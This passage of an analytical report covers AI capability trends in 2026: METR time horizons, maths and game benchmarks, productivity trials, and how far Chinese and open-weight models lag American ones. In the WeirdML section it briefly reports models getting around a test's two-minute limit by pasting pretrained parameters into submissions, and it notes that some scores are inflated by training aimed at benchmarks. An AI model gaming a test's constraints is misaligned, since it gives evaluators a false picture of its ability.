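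Some models never get an estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as missing after the May update. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes only estimates it is confident in. A missing model may be strong, weak or not yet evaluated, so a period without new estimates doesn't mean that models have stopped improving.

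### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on coverage by The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. It also reports that the length of task that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

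The result roughly fits the earlier estimates. An increase from 12 hours in February to a 40-hour week in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, though the two figures come from different tasks. Growth has also been much faster than the long-run trend, which Cotra calculated in January implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's own central forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

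The update also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did much worse. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The working-week result therefore applies to well-defined tasks, not to AI research as a whole.

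METR has also been looking for measures that don't depend on ever longer tasks, such as how much models speed people up. Its earlier experiments found that the models of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, when the best horizons were already around an hour. More recent models sped developers up, but the experiments became unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held back work they expected AI to accelerate.

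METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone a model. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times between models released four months apart. The study used a single task with an easily measured result, so the figure may not hold for other research.

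The strongest models inside companies are harder still to assess from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Newsroom America reports that the speedup may be a factor of two, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other AI developers move faster, so at least one leading company thinks its competitors could gain from what it publishes, even without access to its models.

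### What a 50% horizon leaves out

A model that fails half the time is of limited use when failures are costly or hard to spot. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%. A rough extrapolation of the same curve to 95% gives about three minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

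Running the model again doesn't always help. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon on the old task set, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could help with the mixed group if someone can tell which attempt worked.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work. METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let models automate all jobs. Its estimates of how long tasks take humans come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who already knows the project. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear goals and little need to deal with other people. When METR judged models' work as a whole instead of relying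 on automatic scoring, performance dropped substantially. Horizons also vary widely between fields.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models perform far worse on real work than on tests. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how models perform on work inside those companies. The published comparisons imply that, at 80% success, the models could handle tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam compares these with an expected horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, more than 130 times as long.

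That comparison probably overstates the gap, because the 26.7 hours is a projection from ECI scores, not a METR measurement. If the one-hour figure for Opus 4.6 at 80% success had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about four hours by September, still some 20 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that no model or person could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. But METR's own findings on messy tasks also suggest that there is a real gap, as does Hong's test at Epoch AI, in which no model met the standard for an employee.

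## How much does progress vary from one kind of task to another?

The ECI and the time horizon both rely heavily on mathematics and software, so a rise in either could hide slow progress elsewhere. The table compares results on four tests of quite different skills.

| Test | What the model does | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solves research-level mathematics problems | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
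| WeirdML V2 | writes programs that learn from unusual data | 55–60% (mid-2025) | 84.9% (spring 2026) |
| EBR-bench | plays an obscure board game again and again | no gain from practice (July 2026) | practice adds 2 to 5 objectives out of 21 (October 2026) |
| Slay the Spire | plays a card-based video game on its easiest setting | rare wins (some months earlier) | wins over 90% of games (October 2026) |

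### Mathematics and software

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians and mostly keeps private. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent some weeks on a question in their own field, then condensed the result into a problem with one checkable answer. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens on a problem. It then submits a short program and gets the point only if the program returns the right answer.

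FrontierMath's Tier 4 opened in July 2025 with 50 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems, while most leading models scored zero (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI) lists later scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！*, 2026). Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems now private.

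Part of the jump from 38% to 83% came from repairs to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. A model can't score on a problem whose official answer is wrong, so if all 19 had wrong answers, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original 50. But the repairs explain little of the overall rise, because leaving out those 19 problems would raise o4-mini's score only to about 10%.

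OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, so it could have trained on them. GPT-5.4 Pro's results show no sign of this, since the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Anthropic had no such access, and its Fable 5 still scored 90.2%.

The scoring program checks only the final answer, so a model can earn the point without a proof. According to QbitAI, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

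Tier 4 can no longer distinguish the best models, but harder tests can. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) introduced a set of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two of them (3%) in September. Tier 4 scores were about as low only 14 months before models saturated that test, so a low first score is a poor predictor of how fast progress will be.

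In software, the best evidence of how fast models are improving is still METR's time horizon, which has recently doubled about every four months. Newer tests use larger tasks. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR launched in June 2026, a model rebuilds existing programs from scratch and may work alone for weeks. Some of the programs are tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by early July, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

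### Two tests that looked slow

WeirdML gives a model an unusual machine-learning problem and asks for a program that solves it. In one of the 17 tasks, each example is a cloud of 512 points. Some of the points trace a shape, such as a star, and the rest are noise. The program must learn from 1,000 examples to name the shape. It has two minutes to run on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The model then sees the program's accuracy and any error messages and can submit up to four revisions, with the best submission counting as its result.

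Progress on WeirdML has been fast, although Epoch AI's April study found no acceleration. The best score was between 55% and 60% in mid-2025, and GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% the following spring. The ECI formula, with its slope for WeirdML, converts this rise to about 17 to 19 ECI points, more than the 14 that the best models typically gain in a year. The rise looks modest compared with FrontierMath's partly because WeirdML scores rise gradually as models become more capable.

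EBR-bench measures whether a model gets better with practice. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The part that Epoch AI uses has 21 objectives, and an experienced person takes two to four hours to play through it once. A model normally plays ten times, taking notes as it goes, and its score is the better of its last two playthroughs.

In the first results, published in July 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, three leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs. Their main weakness was in limiting fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the in-game day when the deck is empty. An expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, compared with 2.1 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few decks, though the choice of deck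 can double the maximum score.

This was out of date within three months. In October, Benjamin Ou and a colleague at Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. It exploited one powerful card to bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to test learning more broadly.

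Models have also begun to gain from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a normal run of ten playthroughs with a run of two, in which the model has no time to learn. In July, the difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in the longer run in one set-up, and other leading models completed two or three more. The benchmark's page now reports average scores above the median human's, though only 13 people completed the human trial.

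### Computer use and professional work

METR compared time horizons across fields in July 2025, using existing benchmarks where it knew or could estimate how long the tasks take people. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more, doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Horizons grew most slowly in self-driving, doubling about every 20 months.

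Computer use was therefore far behind but not falling further behind. At one doubling every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap is a delay of about two years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since described the September model as the best yet at using computers and browsers, but that doesn't show whether computer use has caught up with software.

Agents' Last Exam is a recent test of long professional tasks. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 24.0% and Claude Fable 5 came third with 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Most models scored zero on the hardest tier. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so these scores are a baseline for measuring progress and don't show what current models can do.

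AA-Briefcase tests models on projects that would take people several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, a 90-point lead means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Astra did better than Sol on the quality of its analysis but worse on presentation, where Sol still led all models.

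Even a single new model can improve very unevenly. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Astra was right only four percentage points more often than Sol. But its hallucination rate, roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol.

### Why some tasks improve faster

The leading explanation, which Epoch AI proposed in its April study, is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. Such checks cost almost nothing, even over a huge number of attempts. To reward good business advice, a developer needs people or other models to judge it, and they are slower, less consistent and easier to fool.

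Progress depends on which tasks developers choose to train on, as well as on how easily results can be checked. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, in most generations, Claude models had scored higher in software and lower in mathematics than their overall ability would predict. Work in both fields is easy to check automatically, so the pattern probably reflects Anthropic's priorities. Those priorities can change, and the mathematics gap had almost closed by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

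WeirdML and EBR-bench don't fit this explanation well. Both are scored automatically, yet one showed no acceleration, and models didn't improve through practice on the other until recently. Epoch AI answers that developers had not focused their training on tasks like these. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because any difference in how quickly checkable tasks improve can be attributed to whether developers trained on them. Companies rarely publish a full list of their training tasks, so outsiders can't check.

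The sudden progress on EBR-bench is also inconclusive. In July, Epoch AI thought that focused training could plausibly raise scores on the game. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their next models on similar games, or the models may have become better at learning in general. Both explanations are compatible with the gains from practice appearing in several models within a few months, and with the quick rise in scores on Slay the Spire.

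Models have also improved on tasks that are difficult to check automatically. First Proof is a series of research-level mathematics questions that call for written proofs, which are much harder to grade than a single number. In June 2026, the best model got six or seven of ten right, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). Astra's better analysis on AA-Briefcase is another example. Skills that models learn on checkable problems may carry over to related work, or developers may have found good enough ways to reward models directly on tasks that are harder to check.

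Three other factors could explain some of the differences. The first is the format of the test. WeirdML normally doesn't let a model explore the data or try out its program before submitting it, which differs from how developers now train coding agents. The site's experiment with agents removed this restriction for two models. GPT-5.5 rose from 84.9% to 88.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 76.4% to 87.9%, mainly because they came close to the best known result on more of the tasks. Both models also got around the two-minute limit on some tasks by training a network beforehand and pasting its parameters into the submission, but the site's author doubts that this affected the scores much.

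The experiment shows that format matters a lot, since an 8.5-point gap between the two models almost vanished. It doesn't show whether the normal format hid an acceleration. Testing that would require giving older models the same tools and seeing whether the newer ones gained more.

Format has an even larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% when it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserves its reasoning between requests. On EBR-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher (nearly three objectives) when the software condensed its history sooner, while Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower with the same change. These shifts are as large as the gain most leading models now get from practice,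 so small differences between models on EBR-bench mean little.

A second possible explanation is saturation, which now hides further progress on Tier 4 and will soon do so on WeirdML, where the best recorded results on each task average 92.3%. But saturation can't explain why Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML in April, when the leading models still had room to improve. Models can also reach high scores for reasons other than ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding ways to attack software, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Models may have seen the old vulnerabilities in their training data, though the new version may also be harder.

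The WeirdML series includes only about a year of models from before the first reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real change of pace. Models may do badly on some tasks, such as playing an obscure board game, because they saw little about them in training. But on EBR-bench, Epoch AI gave the models the rulebook and, in one version of the July experiment, an expert's strategy guide. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so missing information was not the main problem.

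The checkable-task explanation is still the most useful of these for predicting where progress can be fast, as long as it also accounts for developers' choices. It also helps explain how much foreign developers need American models. A company can write its own mathematics problems and software tests, and a computer can check the answers without a stronger model. Good examples or judgements from a stronger model are more valuable for tasks whose results no program can judge.

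### Passing tests and doing useful work

A check that is easy to run makes training easier, but it may leave out much of what an employer wants. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark, has models repair real faults in open-source projects and runs each project's tests to check the repairs. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers, the people who decide what goes into these projects, reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed and would have rejected roughly half of them. The code came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. The result therefore shows more about how much the tests missed than about what current models can do with feedback.

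The same difficulty arises with whole programs. METR (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recreate two card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as text programs, and the results were mostly playable but somewhat broken. It seemed to the researcher that models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer inspection, while a first look at human work is more informative. If that is right, anyone who judges an agent from a short demonstration will tend to overrate it.

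Productivity trials avoid this problem by measuring how long the whole job takes, including checking and repairing the model's work. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. They knew their projects well, which left less room for AI to help.

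In METR's February 2026 follow-up, newer models sped developers up, probably by more than the raw data showed, because developers held some work back from the trial. Many developers had also started running several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer measured how much they got done. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current models, but METR's trials don't show exactly how much faster developers have become.

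Outside software, benchmarks have used tasks from real occupations to resemble paid work more closely. Epoch AI concluded in a February 2026 report that as models improve on these tests they will also become more economically useful, but that the tasks are too self-contained for good results to indicate full automation. An employee often has to find out what the task is, get information from colleagues and make a new plan when the first one fails.

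Research is an extreme case of such work. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents had six days and a $3,000 budget to produce research papers. The agents reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments capably, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' feedback. Reviewers' scores for the papers ranged from "reject" to "strong reject".

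## How far behind American models are foreign ones?

In summer 2026, the strongest foreign model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Estimates of how far it lagged behind American models ranged from about five weeks to six months. Most drew on published scores for the same few models, so the disagreement comes mainly from the choice of tests and the method of converting scores into months.

### Turning scores into months

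Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, scores 157.3 in the ECI data that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The first American model to score at least that high was GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released on 5 March and scores 158.6. The lag between the two releases is 133 days, or 4.4 months.

This method tends to understate the lag slightly, because GPT-5.4 Pro was better than K3 and American developers may have been able to build a model as good as K3 somewhat earlier. The previous American record-holder, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.2 on 5 February. Counting from that date gives a lag of 5.3 months, which is probably too long because K3 was the better model. Epoch AI's fitted line for reasoning models reached 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months.

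The table shows the results of the first and third methods for K3 and two older models. The range shows the first method's results if the foreign model's true score is at either end of its 90% interval.

| Model | ECI (90% interval) | First American model at or above it | Lag | Range | Lag behind fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (China, July 2026) | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | 2.8–7.1 | 5.1 months |
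| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China, April 2026) | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) | GPT-5 | 8.5 months | 5.2–10.4 | 9.2 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (France, April 2026) | 142.5 (139.7–145.3) | o1 | 16.3 months | 12.4–16.3 | 15.1 months |

The ranges are wide because a few ECI points cover several months of American releases. The ranges also leave out the uncertainty in the American scores, which are estimates too. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro's interval runs from 156.1 to 161.2.

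Tiny differences in score can also change the lag a lot when it is counted from a particular model. DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro scored 155.2, just 0.1 points above GPT-5.2 Pro, so its lag is 6.2 months, counted from GPT-5.3 Codex. If it had scored 0.2 points lower, the lag would be counted from GPT-5.2 Pro and would be 8.0 months. On the fitted line, 0.2 points changes the lag by about five days. The line therefore gives steadier estimates, but it also smooths over real jumps in capability.

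### Why Kimi K3 looked level with the frontier

The choice of tests can matter even more than the method of counting. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured K3's lag on two indexes. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier. That put its lag between 1.2 and 1.6 months. The same method gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The ECI calculation used an unofficial early score of 155.5 for K3, but the official score falls between the same two American models as the early one, so the result is the same.

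The two indexes test different things. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. The ECI includes research-level mathematics, where K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 concludes that the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness better than it measures general capability. That seems fair, so a customer choosing a coding model could reasonably regard K3 as almost as good as the best.

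The claim that China had caught up went further than this result supports. Axios reported that before K3, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. K3's high ranking on the Artificial Analysis index supports his claim for the work the index covers, but not for mathematics or, as later tests showed, cybersecurity.

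Percentage gaps can mislead in a similar way, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close if the scores rise slowly. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind the best American one. But the best Chinese model on the ECI at the time, Zhipu's GLM-5.1, was nearly eight points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, or about seven months of progress at the American pace.

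### The American government's estimate

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Its method resembles the ECI's, except that it gives every task the same slope. It also gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before it saw the results. DeepSeek had little chance to train on two of them, including PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages.

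V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but much lower on PortBench (44% against 78%) and on a mostly private set of visual puzzles (46% against 79%). Based on CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

In DeepSeek's own results, on tests it selected, V4 Pro looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were roughly two months old. It was eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

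The Decoder's news report *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. NIST, which houses CAISI, says the government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. But CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro agrees with Epoch AI's data, which also match the model to GPT-5 and give a lag of 8.5 months. The two analyses share some benchmarks, so they are not fully independent.

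The Decoder's second objection was stronger. CAISI's chart suggested that the gap was widening, but an independent index showed it staying about the same. K3, a later release, was also closer to the American frontier than V4 Pro had been, which is further evidence against a widening gap.

### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Many estimates measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. That lag is often close to the one between China and the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. But the two comparisons are not the same, since Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, among the best Chinese models of late 2025, was closed, and several American companies publish weights.

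Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, the researchers compared the best open-weight model with the most recent record-holder, from the US or elsewhere, that wasn't clearly better. They counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated versions of the data. When they required it to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months. The six-month figure is the one comparable with K3's 4.4 months.

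Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure using METR's time horizons. It estimated that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as those the best open-weight models could, and that closed models' time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, open-weight models were 4.4 months behind. METR's own doubling time of 131 days would make the lag 3.4 months, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate of growth.

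*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to match its score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, though neither model had changed, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until an open-weight developer releases a better model.

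Raschka dates a model from the day its weights come out, which can also add to the measured lag. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by this count, but customers could use it through Moonshot's service 11 days before its weights came out.

The best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind K3.1 Pro. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier. The best open-weight models now come from China, so foreign developers could still download the strongest one if American companies stopped releasing theirs.

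Whether the open-weight lag is shrinking depends on how the scores are combined. In mid-2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that open-weight models would catch up on that date. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed at just under five months. It had fallen from 15 months to one or two in coding but had grown moderately on most other tests. Raschka's 93-day figure is for 3 December 2026, the day the lag was projected to reach zero.

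### The gap with China since 2023

In early September 2023, GPT-4 was about 24 ECI points ahead of the best Chinese model, Baichuan2-13B. Alibaba's Qwen-14B cut the lead to 14 points before the end of the month. The lead was down to three points by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, but widened to seven in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The November gap is nine points in an older version of Epoch AI's data, because both countries' scores have since changed slightly.

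These figures depend a lot on who released a model last. On 15 July 2026 the American lead was nine points, and the next day Kimi K3 reduced it to five. Since then, Claude Fable 5.2 has raised the American record to 174. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on the ECI as it does on Raschka's index, it would score about 164, making the current lead about 10 points. The lag would still be only about three months, because American models improved unusually quickly in the autumn.

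Another measure of the gap is how long each American record stood before a Chinese model matched it. The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

| American model | ECI | First Chinese model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 18.2 months |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4.3 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 7.2 months |
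| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5.3 months |

Chinese developers matched the first reasoning models very quickly, then took longer to match their successors. From mid-2025 the delay began to shrink again. The last row makes this improvement look slightly larger than it was, because the table can only include records that a Chinese model had matched. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, was still ahead of every Chinese model on 1 September, almost six months later.

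Epoch AI's own analysis covers 2023 to the end of 2025 and gives an average lag of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. In that analysis, China matched GPT-4 in May 2024, four months earlier than in the table, partly because Epoch treats scores within one point as equal. R1's lag can defensibly be counted from o1-mini, which fits the four-month minimum, or from o1, the first American model to score higher than R1, which gives only 34 days.

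Chinese models have improved almost as fast as American ones. From R1 to K3, the Chinese record rose 17.6 points in 18 months, or about 12 points a year. The American record rose about 13 points a year from o1 to Fable 5. If American releases stopped, 12 points a year would be a reasonable baseline for judging whether Chinese progress had stalled.

Other foreign countries have at times been ahead of China. In September 2023, Falcon-180B, from the United Arab Emirates, scored nine points higher than Baichuan2-13B. In July 2024, France's Mistral was ahead of every Chinese developer and only 3.5 months behind the United States. By April 2026, Mistral's best model was 16 months behind. Mistral could use American models and read American papers throughout this period, so such access is not enough to keep a developer close to the frontier.

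A lag also doesn't predict how long the next catch-up will take. In July, scaling01 extended both countries' ECI trends and estimated that China would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027. Anthropic had announced that model in April, with an estimated score of 161, so the projected catch-up time was 11 months, even though K3 was only about five months behind. If K3.1 Pro scores about 164, China matched Mythos Preview by early November, seven months after the announcement.

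### A wider gap in cybersecurity

A week after Kimi K3's release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses on the target, which the American models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities and K3 achieved for none.

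The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it had the necessary skills but rarely used them all successfully in a single attempt. The network had no active defenders, and nothing happened if the model set off an alarm.

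The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks, but had no verified successes on the harder of two sets of tasks.

Earlier Chinese models were also weak in cybersecurity. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition, 93% to 92%, but scored 40% to GPT-5's 74% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness, since Anthropic's filters block the relevant answers. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, none of them in cybersecurity, so it may have put less effort into the field.

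A difference of 44 percentage points doesn't translate directly into months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before AISI tested K3, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as American models released four months earlier. On the longer network attacks, it performed most like Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

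UK AISI warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The K3 results show that Moonshot had not matched it by July. The large gap in scores could therefore come from a sudden American advance a few months earlier, and K3 could be about as many months behind in cybersecurity as it is elsewhere. To find out, the testers would need to report when an American model first scored 32% on ExploitBench.

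### Why the true lag is probably longer

Training aimed at public benchmarks probably inflates open-weight models' scores more than those of closed models. The clearest evidence comes from an analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks, which measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. In spring 2026 the lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. The recent results were similar when only Chinese open-weight models were counted.

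Private benchmarks can exaggerate the gap too. OpenAI had access to many of the FrontierMath problems, for example, and some of the other "private" tests were only partly private. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosts, whose faults can lower the scores. CAISI tried to rule this out by running V4 Pro itself on cloud-based chips and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. It still found an eight-month lag, so faulty hosting is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

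Scores also depend on how much a model is allowed to write. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot ran K3's published tests at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol needed on similar tests. A model that needs more tokens for the same score is less capable in practice because it is slower and often costs more. After allowing for this and for training aimed at benchmarks, thezvi put K3 at least four months behind and more likely six.

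CAISI and UK AISI limit the number of tokens instead, which makes the comparison fairer but can cut off a model that would have succeeded with more. The limits probably didn't distort UK AISI's short-task results much, because the same American models remained the closest matches when UK AISI allowed far more tokens. UK AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

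Unreleased American models are the hardest part of the gap to measure. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, nine days before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting from that date lengthens K3's lag only from 133 days to 142. Including unreleased models could have a much larger effect on the American lead in points. scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 when K3 came out in July. If that is right about GPT-6 Astra, which later scored between 166 and 169, the real lead at that time was nine to 12 points, compared with five among released models.

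Chinese companies also finish models some time before they release them, so only the difference between the two countries' delays adds to the lag. scaling01 estimates that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

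## What do foreign developers take from American releases?

Spillovers could partly explain why the gap between American and foreign models is short. A spillover is a gain that a developer makes from someone else's work without paying for it. Foreign developers can gain from American companies in five ways, which depend on different kinds of release.

| Channel | The least that American companies must release | What foreign developers keep if releases end |
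|---|---|---|
| Training on a model's answers | a closed model | answers they have already collected |
| Using a model to clean data, grade answers or write code | a closed model, available while the work goes on | the cleaned data and finished code, but no new help |
| Studying papers and open weights | a paper or a set of weights | everything already public |
| Learning that something can be done | a convincing announcement | the knowledge |
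| Hiring people from American companies | nothing | the people, and the chance to hire more |

### Answers as training data

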